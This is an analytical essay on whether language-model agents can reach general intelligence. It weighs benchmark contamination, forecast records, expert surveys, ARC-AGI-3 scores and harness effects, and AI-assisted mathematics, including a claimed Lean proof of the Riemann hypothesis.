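Contamination also makes failures less informative. A failure would have lowered the probability of the basis view from 50% to 18% on the clean test, but only to 29% on the contaminated one.

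More tests help if their results are independent. Three clean successes would multiply the odds by 512, and three contaminated ones by about 4. But if all three tests came from the same leaked collection, they would provide little more evidence than one.

### What each position predicts

The table shows what holders of each view should expect from agents built on language models, if they follow their own arguments.

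| What the test varies | Replacement view | Component view | Basis view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Success drops sharply away from the training data, in each new generation | The drop remains until someone adds the missing part | The drop shrinks with each generation |
| Disguised wording | Large losses | Losses, unless a separate solver handles the structure | Small losses |
| Length of task | A ceiling that more training hardly moves | Longer tasks need separate planning or memory modules | Length grows as steps become more reliable and agents repair more errors |
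| Improvement during use | Levels off early | Levels off with notes alone, but continues with a module for lasting learning | Notes and files are enough to keep pace with a new employee |
| Verifier | Performance collapses without one | Reliable work always needs a separate one | Agents increasingly check their own work or build the checker |
| Systems that aren't language models | Overtake language models given equal experience | Lose alone, but improve a hybrid | Lose on most unfamiliar jobs |

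Some of these predictions no longer help distinguish the positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% of its planning score when researchers disguised the names, so another success of that kind would surprise almost nobody. Failures on unfamiliar tasks are also hard to interpret, because they may not be specific to language models. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the networks behind current AI work like "a glorified lookup table" with gaps. As an example, he says ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs. But the strongest Go programs learned mainly by playing against themselves, which is closer to the method Sutton favours than to text prediction.

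The row on improvement during use best separates the component view from the basis view, provided the testers know which parts the agent has. Suppose, again only for illustration, that all three views start with a probability of one third. Suppose also that the probability of an agent with only notes and files learning a job as fast as a new employee is 0.1 on the replacement view, 0.3 on the component view and 0.8 on the basis view. If the agent succeeds, the probabilities of the three views become 8%, 25% and 67%. If the agent also had a module that updated its weights every night, the probabilities of success might instead be 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. Success would then raise the component and basis views from one third to 40% each, so it would not help distinguish between them.

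The last row has a different problem because most rival systems aren't available to compare. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence haven't released general agents. Until someone does, failures by language models can weaken the basis view but can't show that a different core would do better.

### Controls for a decisive test

Testers could invent 100 office jobs at fictional companies, each with its own rules, files and difficult customers, and have an agent work at each job for a simulated month. The agent's score would be meaningful only if the test had several controls.

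The tasks have to be private, so testers should write them after the model's training ends, publish only samples, and prevent the developer from keeping the prompts. Even then, a new task can resemble an old one, so each task also needs close variants. One variant changes the names and wording but leaves the right actions the same. Another keeps the wording but changes one rule, for example so that refunds on sale items need a photograph and refunds above £200 don't. An agent that keeps applying the old rule is relying on what usually happens in similar tasks.

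Equal budgets are harder to define. A language model uses far more computing power than a conventional planner, but the planner may need months of an expert's time to write. Testers could fix computing cost, attempts and engineering time, then repeat the comparison at several budgets. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set out the terms of a public bet about AI, suggesting about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The terms allow some tailoring, but not a system built for a single task. They are reasonable for a bet about what is feasible but rather generous for a test of general ability, since ten person-weeks of engineering can put a lot of human knowledge about a job into the software.

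The human baseline should come from people who have never done the job. Their performance shows that people can learn it from the materials provided, and how quickly. Comparing the agent with an experienced professional shows whether it is good enough to hire, but the agent could match the professional because its training data covered the profession, rather than because it learned the job from the materials.

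Using the same harness for every model prevents a similar confusion. If one model gets carefully written tools and another gets a bare prompt, the difference in their scores is partly due to the engineers' work. But better tools are among the known means of progress under the basis view, so a fair test would run every model twice, once in a shared simple harness and once in the best harness its developer can supply without seeing the tasks.

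Finally, testers should remove the system's notes, then its verifier, then its ability to retry, and measure how much the score drops each time. They should also replace the language model with a conventional planner or a network that never learned from text. If the scores barely change after that replacement, the system's performance didn't depend much on the language model.

These comparisons need more tasks than many tests have. With 50 tasks and a success rate of about 60%, the standard error of one agent's score is 7 percentage points. If two agents are tested on separate sets of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 10 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be luck. With 400 tasks in each set, it drops to 3.5 points. Giving both agents the same tasks also helps, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out.

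### Revenue, users and average scores

High revenue is likely on all three views, because a company can make a great deal of money from a system that only retrieves, as web search engines did for decades. Low revenue is weak evidence too. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes a long-running Stanford study's verdict that AI "is not yet paying its way", but Thomas Dietterich, who contributed to a survey of AI researchers, told Live Science that big technological advances have taken 10 to 20 years to show big returns. The $56 billion that venture capitalists put into generative AI in 2024 shows what investors believed. User numbers mostly show that people find a product convenient, which they can do without trusting it with a month's work.

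An average benchmark score can be high even when a system lacks an important ability, because that ability may be a small part of the average. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes an "AGI score" that gives ten abilities equal weight. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with most of the gain coming from images, audio, mathematics and a larger context window. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for continual learning would score 90%, but Sutton would say it still lacked the most important ability.

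### Forecasts that have come due

Past predictions are another kind of evidence, though people rarely score both sides by the same rules. Under a sensible rule in the annual State of AI Report, a forecast with several conditions has to meet all of them (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). By the report's own count, two of its ten forecasts for the past year came true, five partly did and three failed.

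The table applies that rule to both optimistic and sceptical forecasts, using the original wording where possible. Most come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that collects and scores forecasts. Marcus (2025) made two of the sceptical forecasts. The medal entry and the forecast about agents come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website whose compilers are anonymous.

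| Forecast | Made by | Leaning | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "something nearby that's easy for humans won't be solved" | Jessica Taylor, 2023 | Sceptical | 2025 | Wrong |
| AI "smarter than any one human" | Elon Musk, 2024 | Optimistic | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| A reasoning model "solves a millennium prize math problem in 2025" (60% likely) | Aidan McLau, 2024 | Optimistic | End of 2025 | Wrong |
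| "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | Marcus | Sceptical | End of 2025 | Right |
| "No single system will solve more than 4" of ten listed tasks | Marcus | Sceptical | End of 2025 | Right |
| "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Dario Amodei, 2025 | Optimistic | September 2025 | Wrong, depending on the measure |
| AI agents join the workforce | Sam Altman | Optimistic | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong |
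| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Not stated | Optimistic | 2025 | Right |
| "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year" | An anonymous account, 2025 | Optimistic | End of 2025 | Wrong (best score about 37%) |
| Number theory papers good enough for a top journal, for $100,000 or less each | Tamay Besiroglu, 2025 | Optimistic | 2030 | Right, years early |

Taylor's 2023 forecast was about a word puzzle in which the model had to produce 20 words, with two words appearing twice in a row and two appearing three times in a row. Taylor thought a model might solve that exact puzzle but would fail at some similar one that people found easy, and later admitted to underestimating progress, "especially from reasoning models". The number theory forecast was a bet between Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt. The odds were 3:1 in Besiroglu's favour, so Litt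 should have thought the chance that Besiroglu would win was below 25%. Litt conceded in 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

In this small sample, the sceptics were wrong about narrow tasks with definite standards but right about general ability. The optimists were mostly wrong about general ability and whole jobs, at least by the dates they gave. Newport says in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that nothing like the successful coding agents appeared for other types of work that year. In one case, ChatGPT's agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Kambhampati and Sutton would expect this pattern if models improve most where something can check their answers. Supporters of the basis view would also expect it if progress simply comes first on checkable tasks.

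Each side's forecasting record is weaker evidence than it seems. Predicting that general AI won't arrive this year is easy, and someone who had done so every year since 1956 would have an excellent record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of 17 "high confidence" forecasts for 2025 as correct, but Marcus both made and judged them. Taylor notes a selection effect in the other direction, since people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect rapid progress.

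Grading forecasts only as right or wrong also leaves out how close they came. McLau's forecast was wrong for 2025, but an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, followed in November 2026. Whether Amodei's forecast was right depends on what "the code" means. Taylor marks it false "in the relevant sense" and rejects counting lines, although that is arguably the most literal reading.

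Supporters of rival methods have also missed their predicted deadlines. A forum user predicted in 2025 that within six months, research on networks that learn continually would produce a small model at GPT-4's level that was "constantly learning and updating weights", but it produced no such model in that time.

Claims that language models will *never* do something are harder to score, because they have no deadline and often no test. In a conversation Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun said that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday common sense and planning. Evidence can count against this only after somebody chooses the everyday tasks and a pass mark. Optimistic forecasts are just as hard to score when their terms are undefined. The State of AI Report's last forecast for the coming year is "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that it includes no definition.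 Musser notes that the meaning of the term has slipped, which gives a forecaster even more room to declare success.

*Hurtling through 2026*, a set of forecasts, gives easier and harder versions of its tasks so that a near miss still provides information. One harder version is to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired human-made game. According to two AI models, this clearly hadn't happened yet. Using language models to judge the progress of language models is convenient, but a decisive test would need human players.

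### What surveys of experts can add

In the most quoted survey on this subject, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (wording as quoted by Fortune, 2025). Live Science presented this as a judgement on scaling up large language models, but the question covered all current approaches to AI. It was also only about scaling those approaches, which is narrower than whether they are a dead end.

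Sutton and LeCun could both have answered "unlikely" in the survey. So could Cao, who wants to keep the language model and add a symbolic part, and anyone who thinks language models need one more big idea. The answer therefore counts mainly against the view that scaling language models is enough to produce general agentic intelligence. Another result bears more directly on the dispute. According to The Decoder, 60% of respondents expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, which favours something like Cao's design.

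AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them in academia, and they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI, for example, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. Later events have also weakened some of the reasoning behind the answers. Live Science reported that respondents pointed to stagnating benchmark scores and to the fact that GPT-5 had not been released. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than five months later, and scores kept rising.

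A newer survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, covers dates but not scaling. Its panel consisted of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Treating 2050 as the date with even odds in that case, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, lower than the date alone suggests.

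That definition doesn't depend on how the system works, so an AGI built from a language model and one built by Silver's company without any human data would both confirm the forecast.

Expert opinion is one source of evidence, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording of questions strongly affects the answers and that experts have no track record on AGI itself. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

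On nearer-term questions, experts have recently been too cautious. The institute's panel forecast the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so about a year later. One early success can't show that 60% was wrong, but both results suggest that the panel's cautious timelines aren't strong evidence of a fundamental limit.

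### Bets that are still open

Some forecasts can be checked soon. Musk said in 2025 that if AI smarter than any human at anything didn't arrive that year, it would come "next year for sure", so his deadline is 31 December 2026. Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027 that could, among other things, match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work independently for days or weeks.

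Two forecasts for 2035 in Taylor's collection contradict each other. Sutton says language models will no longer be "representative of the leading edge of AI" within about ten years. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expects no new trends by then beyond transformers, larger pretraining runs, reasoning and more kinds of input. McGrew will have been wrong if most leading systems in 2035 learn without pretraining on human text, and Sutton will have been wrong if they are larger versions of today's reasoning models.

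Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a good test for practical work. His median forecast is that by 2028 an AI will be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes finding receipts on different websites and chasing people for invoices. The job is long, much of it involves other people, and no program can check the result at each step. The agent also couldn't learn from tax guides in its training data which of Patel's suppliers forgot to send an invoice. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* applies a similar test to its author's own tasks. It gives a 10% chance that by the end of 2026, AI will be able to recreate the interactive interface of a complex economic model on the first try, well enough that the author would use it.

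The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, ends in December 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert and writing legal briefs without invented cases. He staked $20,000 against $2,000, which makes sense as a pure wager only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. Early on, 54 forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

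Four of the tasks on the list, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book or making a Nobel-quality discovery, are at or beyond the level of the most capable people. Brundage needs AI to do at least two of these to win, even if it can do all the others. His losing would be weak evidence against the basis view, since nearly all people would also fall short of that standard. His winning would be stronger evidence for it, especially if one system did most of the tasks.

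The most useful task on the list may be learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and then solving original puzzles in it. Testers can design games that nobody has written about, change their rules, and count how many moves an untrained person needs.

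## Tests in games whose rules the agent must discover

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test puts an agent into an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules or the goal, and counts the moves it needs. The test grew out of François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

To measure that, a tester has to control both. Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. As in ARC-AGI-2, the solver must infer a hidden rule from pairs of coloured grids. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

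Language models took four years to get from 0% on this test, with GPT-3, to 5%, with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Then o3, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize responded in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which took people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), o3 at medium effort scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found seven systems with results on both tests, all of which lost between 23% and 77% of their score on the second.

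The grid puzzles also had a weakness as a test of agents. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they all share one narrow structure, in which each puzzle has a single correct answer and requires no exploration. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced them with games that the player has to figure out by acting.

### One game and its score

Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, explains the rules of a game called ls20, as it stood in a preview version. A person sees a maze of coloured shapes. A language model gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Neither knows which shape it controls. A player might proceed like this:

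1. Press a key and compare the two screens. One block has moved, so that is probably the player's piece. A small purple dot has also vanished from a row at the top.
2. Move again. Another dot vanishes, so the row seems to show how many moves are left.
3. Cross an unexplained object. The pattern that the player carries changes, for example by rotating.
4. Reach the target. Nothing happens until the carried pattern matches the target's colour, shape and rotation, so the player has to visit the right objects first and still have enough moves to get there.

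In later levels, the player also has to check that each stop leaves enough moves to reach the next one. The first level is a tutorial, and pressing keys at random wins it once in 355 tries. For other levels, ARC Prize allowed at most one random win in 10,000 tries. Its designers also tested whether games were distinct. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

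An agent's score on a level depends on its number of actions, a, compared with a human baseline, h:

S = (h/a)²

Thinking and running code do not lower the score, and the credit for beating the baseline is capped. If people need 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 gets 25% for the level. An agent that takes 100 gets 4%, and the software stops it at that point. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it would score 10%.

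The human baseline is higher than the average person's performance. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that humans score 100%, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median performance of those who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48%. The average person also fell short of 100% on the older puzzles, solving 76% of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of ARC-AGI-2, according to the survey.

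### The scores on private games

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models and half for its annual competition. Only the private games count towards official scores. They are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics.

At launch the best model scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both stayed below 1%. The models made three kinds of error: they noticed what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it, wrongly applied ideas from a familiar game, or won an early level without learning anything they could use later. The retrieval argument predicts the second error.

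Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5's result comes from 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The last three rows come from results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already covered GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in November.

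| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

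The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores come from different settings. ARC Prize reports that changing the harness raised the model's score from 54.8% to 99.9% at high reasoning effort and from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort. At medium effort, the model scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter, so extra effort helped a lot only with the standard harness. Effort may matter more there because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on every move.

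Actions are also the only resource included in the score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 games once. The human testers earned $115–140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. Computing is not the most important resource under Chollet's general definition, but the difference in cost would matter to an employer.

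### What the harness changes

OpenAI's experiment in July shows how much a model can lose when software discards its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly, so the company examined what the official harness gave it. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 screens.

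OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. A model that loses its reasoning after every move would struggle to connect one observation with the next, so some of the errors that ARC Prize saw in the spring may have come from forgetting rather than bad reasoning.

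Schema, a harness from the start-up Impossible Research, goes further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, say it has models "play like physicists":

1. The model decides which cells form objects and which of their properties to track.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. It compares the program's predictions with the record of what has happened in the game, and corrects the program where they differ.
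4. It plans inside the program, where trying a move costs nothing, and then plays the plan in the real game.

The program is a world model in LeCun's sense, but a language model wrote it in ordinary code within minutes or hours, without training on video.

Schema scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are generous because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, although the test is supposed to measure a first encounter. ARC Prize also warns that public games do not measure progress towards AGI. Its example is a harness from Duke University, with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one public game and 0% on another.

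Models may not need to be told to work like physicists. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a computer, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far, with no instructions about strategy. As 凤凰网 reports, the model scored 96.2% on the public games. It wrote 269 programs, including code to read the screen in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and working simulators in nine. The article compares this with the official score of 30.2%, but that was on the harder private games, so the difference can't all be due to the computer.

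*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) separated the parts more carefully. Four versions of one agent played the 25 public games with the same tools. The first only had to describe the game in words. The second had to maintain a program that simulated the game, and the third also had to simplify that program regularly. The fourth added replay verification, in which the agent runs its past actions through the program and checks that every predicted screen matches the recorded one. This check can prove the program wrong, but it can't show that the program predicts correctly in situations the agent hasn't tried.

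With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the fourth version always did best, though sometimes only narrowly and at a much higher cost. But using a better model often made more difference than changing versions, and with GPT-5.5 the agent that wrote descriptions beat the one that had to write simulators. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed every level with descriptions alone, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Since all four versions could write and run code at any time, the experiment shows only that a strong model doesn't need to be told to build a world model.

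Harnesses have become simpler accordingly. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) replaced a team of six specialised agents, with 1,821 lines of instructions, with a single agent that has 50. With this agent, Sol scored 85.1% on the public games. The agent must attach a prediction to each batch of moves, so every batch is also an experiment. The winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award, Alexis Fox and co-authors, keep a complete record of the game and let the model search it with code. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, says this kind of searchable log achieves scores similar to those of Schema and one other specialised harness with a quarter to a fifth of the tokens, or less.

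### Open models and small networks

Entrants in ARC Prize's competition have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, which excludes the commercial models. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran an open language model with 176 billion parameters on one graphics card for nine hours. The agent learned each test game with no weight training, using only its context window and its own files, where it kept confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

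Like the results of Mirtaheri and colleagues, Frieder's result is evidence that a system with fixed weights can learn something new over a short period. It is less clear how much the system had practised beforehand. One of Frieder's selected submissions in each contest used weights from reinforcement learning, and the system was set up to record its own runs for that training. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any one.

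The same contest gave some encouragement to people who doubt that language models are needed. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, close to the 37.6% scored a year earlier by Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model on the test. ARC Prize (2025) had already given awards to even smaller networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, improves its answer in up to 16 rounds and solved 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for every puzzle and looks for the shortest description that fits the examples. It solved about 20% of the older puzzles.

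These networks show that a system can infer abstract rules from very few examples without training on text. They are still limited evidence for the replacement view. The puzzles are static, and Frieder's language-model system scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard as the 76-million-parameter network, though it has about 2,300 times as many parameters.

In interactive games, the nearest rival to language models is StochasticGoose, which won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its small network used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It is closer than a language model to the kind of learner Sutton wants, and it scored much higher than the language models of March 2026 did on the final test, although the games were different. But it made progress by trying as many actions as possible until it happened to win, an approach the scoring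 formula now penalizes heavily.

### Adaptation, memory or practice?

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), published after GPT-6 Astra's launch, is partly right, because the harness added 36 to 45 percentage points at the two highest-scoring settings. But that harness contains no strategy for playing games. It gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, which is how OpenAI trains and deploys its models. Scores with the standard harness also rose from 7.8% in July to 81.2% in December, and most of that rise must come from the models. Results differed between models in Berman's setup too, where Opus 5 reached 96.2% but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 73.7%, with about three times as many actions.

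A supporter of the component view could still say that memory was the missing part. That depends on whether notes, logs and summaries count as a part. The basis view already assumes these known methods, and none of them changes the model's weights.

The more serious doubt is how much the results depend on practice. In December 2025, and again in January 2026, ARC Prize claimed that current models' reasoning was tied to their knowledge, and that they could reliably automate a task only if their training covered the subject and something could check the answers. One piece of evidence came from Gemini 3. The prompt gave it a grid of numbers without mentioning ARC or its colours, but its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC data.

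Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't solve this problem. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model would probably have practised on something similar to any secret puzzle.

ARC Prize contrasted this with human reasoning, which it says is not bound by knowledge. That is an overstatement, since someone who knows no medicine can't reason their way to a diagnosis. But people do solve unfamiliar puzzles after a few minutes, which language models did not do in early 2026.

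ARC-AGI-3 makes practice harder by using private games with different mechanics from the public ones, but developers can generate new games in bulk, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they have done this. Two results suggest that practice doesn't fully explain the scores. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score by changing the harness settings while keeping the same weights, so the model already had an ability that didn't show under the original settings. However, Rodionov points out that Sol came out after the public games did, so it may have trained on them. Astra's result is stronger evidence because it comes from private games, where it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking it. Astra could have learned this method by practicing on similar games, but it couldn't have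 learned the rules of a particular private game that way.

The evidence best supports the view that the strongest models can now learn a new game of this general type as efficiently as people can, if they retain their earlier reasoning. Whether this makes them intelligent in Chollet's sense depends on how much practice they needed, which the score doesn't measure. The history of the series fits the predictions of both critics and supporters. Scores fell to almost zero with each new format, as people who credit the models' success to knowledge coverage would expect. But recovery took five years for ARC-AGI-1, less than two for ARC-AGI-2 and under six months for ARC-AGI-3.

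Even a perfect score doesn't measure much of what the critics say is missing. The games don't test the lasting learning that Sutton asks about, because each one is short and the agent carries nothing over to the next. They also hardly test how an agent handles actions it can't undo, because some have an undo button and the human testers could restart a level whenever they liked.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The first results will be the most informative, because they will come from models trained before anyone outside ARC Prize had seen the format. If models again start near zero and catch up after a few months, practice on similar tasks will seem to explain much of the improvement. Immediate success would be much harder to explain by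 knowledge coverage.

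## Proofs and ideas that were not in the training data

ARC-AGI-4 will set puzzles that are supposed to require new ideas. Mathematics already has plenty of such tasks, since nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. But it can be hard to know whether a problem is unsolved, as OpenAI found in October 2025.

### Ten solutions that already existed

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on a website as open or solved. In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem listed as open, and it found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

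eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts what happened next. Sellke wrote, accurately, that the problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, as The Decoder explains, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Old solutions had turned up before, too. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of them had solutions that were already years old.

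GPT-5 had done document search, which was useful because it saved people from working on problems that others had already solved. But a solution alone doesn't show whether a model found it in existing work or worked it out itself, so someone has to check the literature. OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when one of its models disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company published supporting remarks by mathematicians, including Bloom.

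### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had no forgotten solution to find. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove this conjecture about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which they extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. According to the hypothesis, ζ(s) is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points where the real part of s is 1/2. The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate of this number is off by less than 2 × 10^10, or about one part in 100 million.

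On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge published no conventional paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

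Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's account. The proof descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on an easier relative of the hypothesis, about how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial of degree D that is zero at each of the N solutions, with multiplicity m. Multiplicity counts repeated zeros, so x³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 0. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, which gives

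mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

The higher the multiplicity, the tighter the limit on N. But multiplicity depends on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and guided the work to a setting where they might apply to the primes. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to "make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs", and says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

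*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains how the proof uses the chains to locate the zeros of the zeta function. For any small ε, the chains help show that certain sums over primes stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout arbitrarily late ranges of x. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would contradict that bound, so there are none. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros with a real part between 0 and 1/2.

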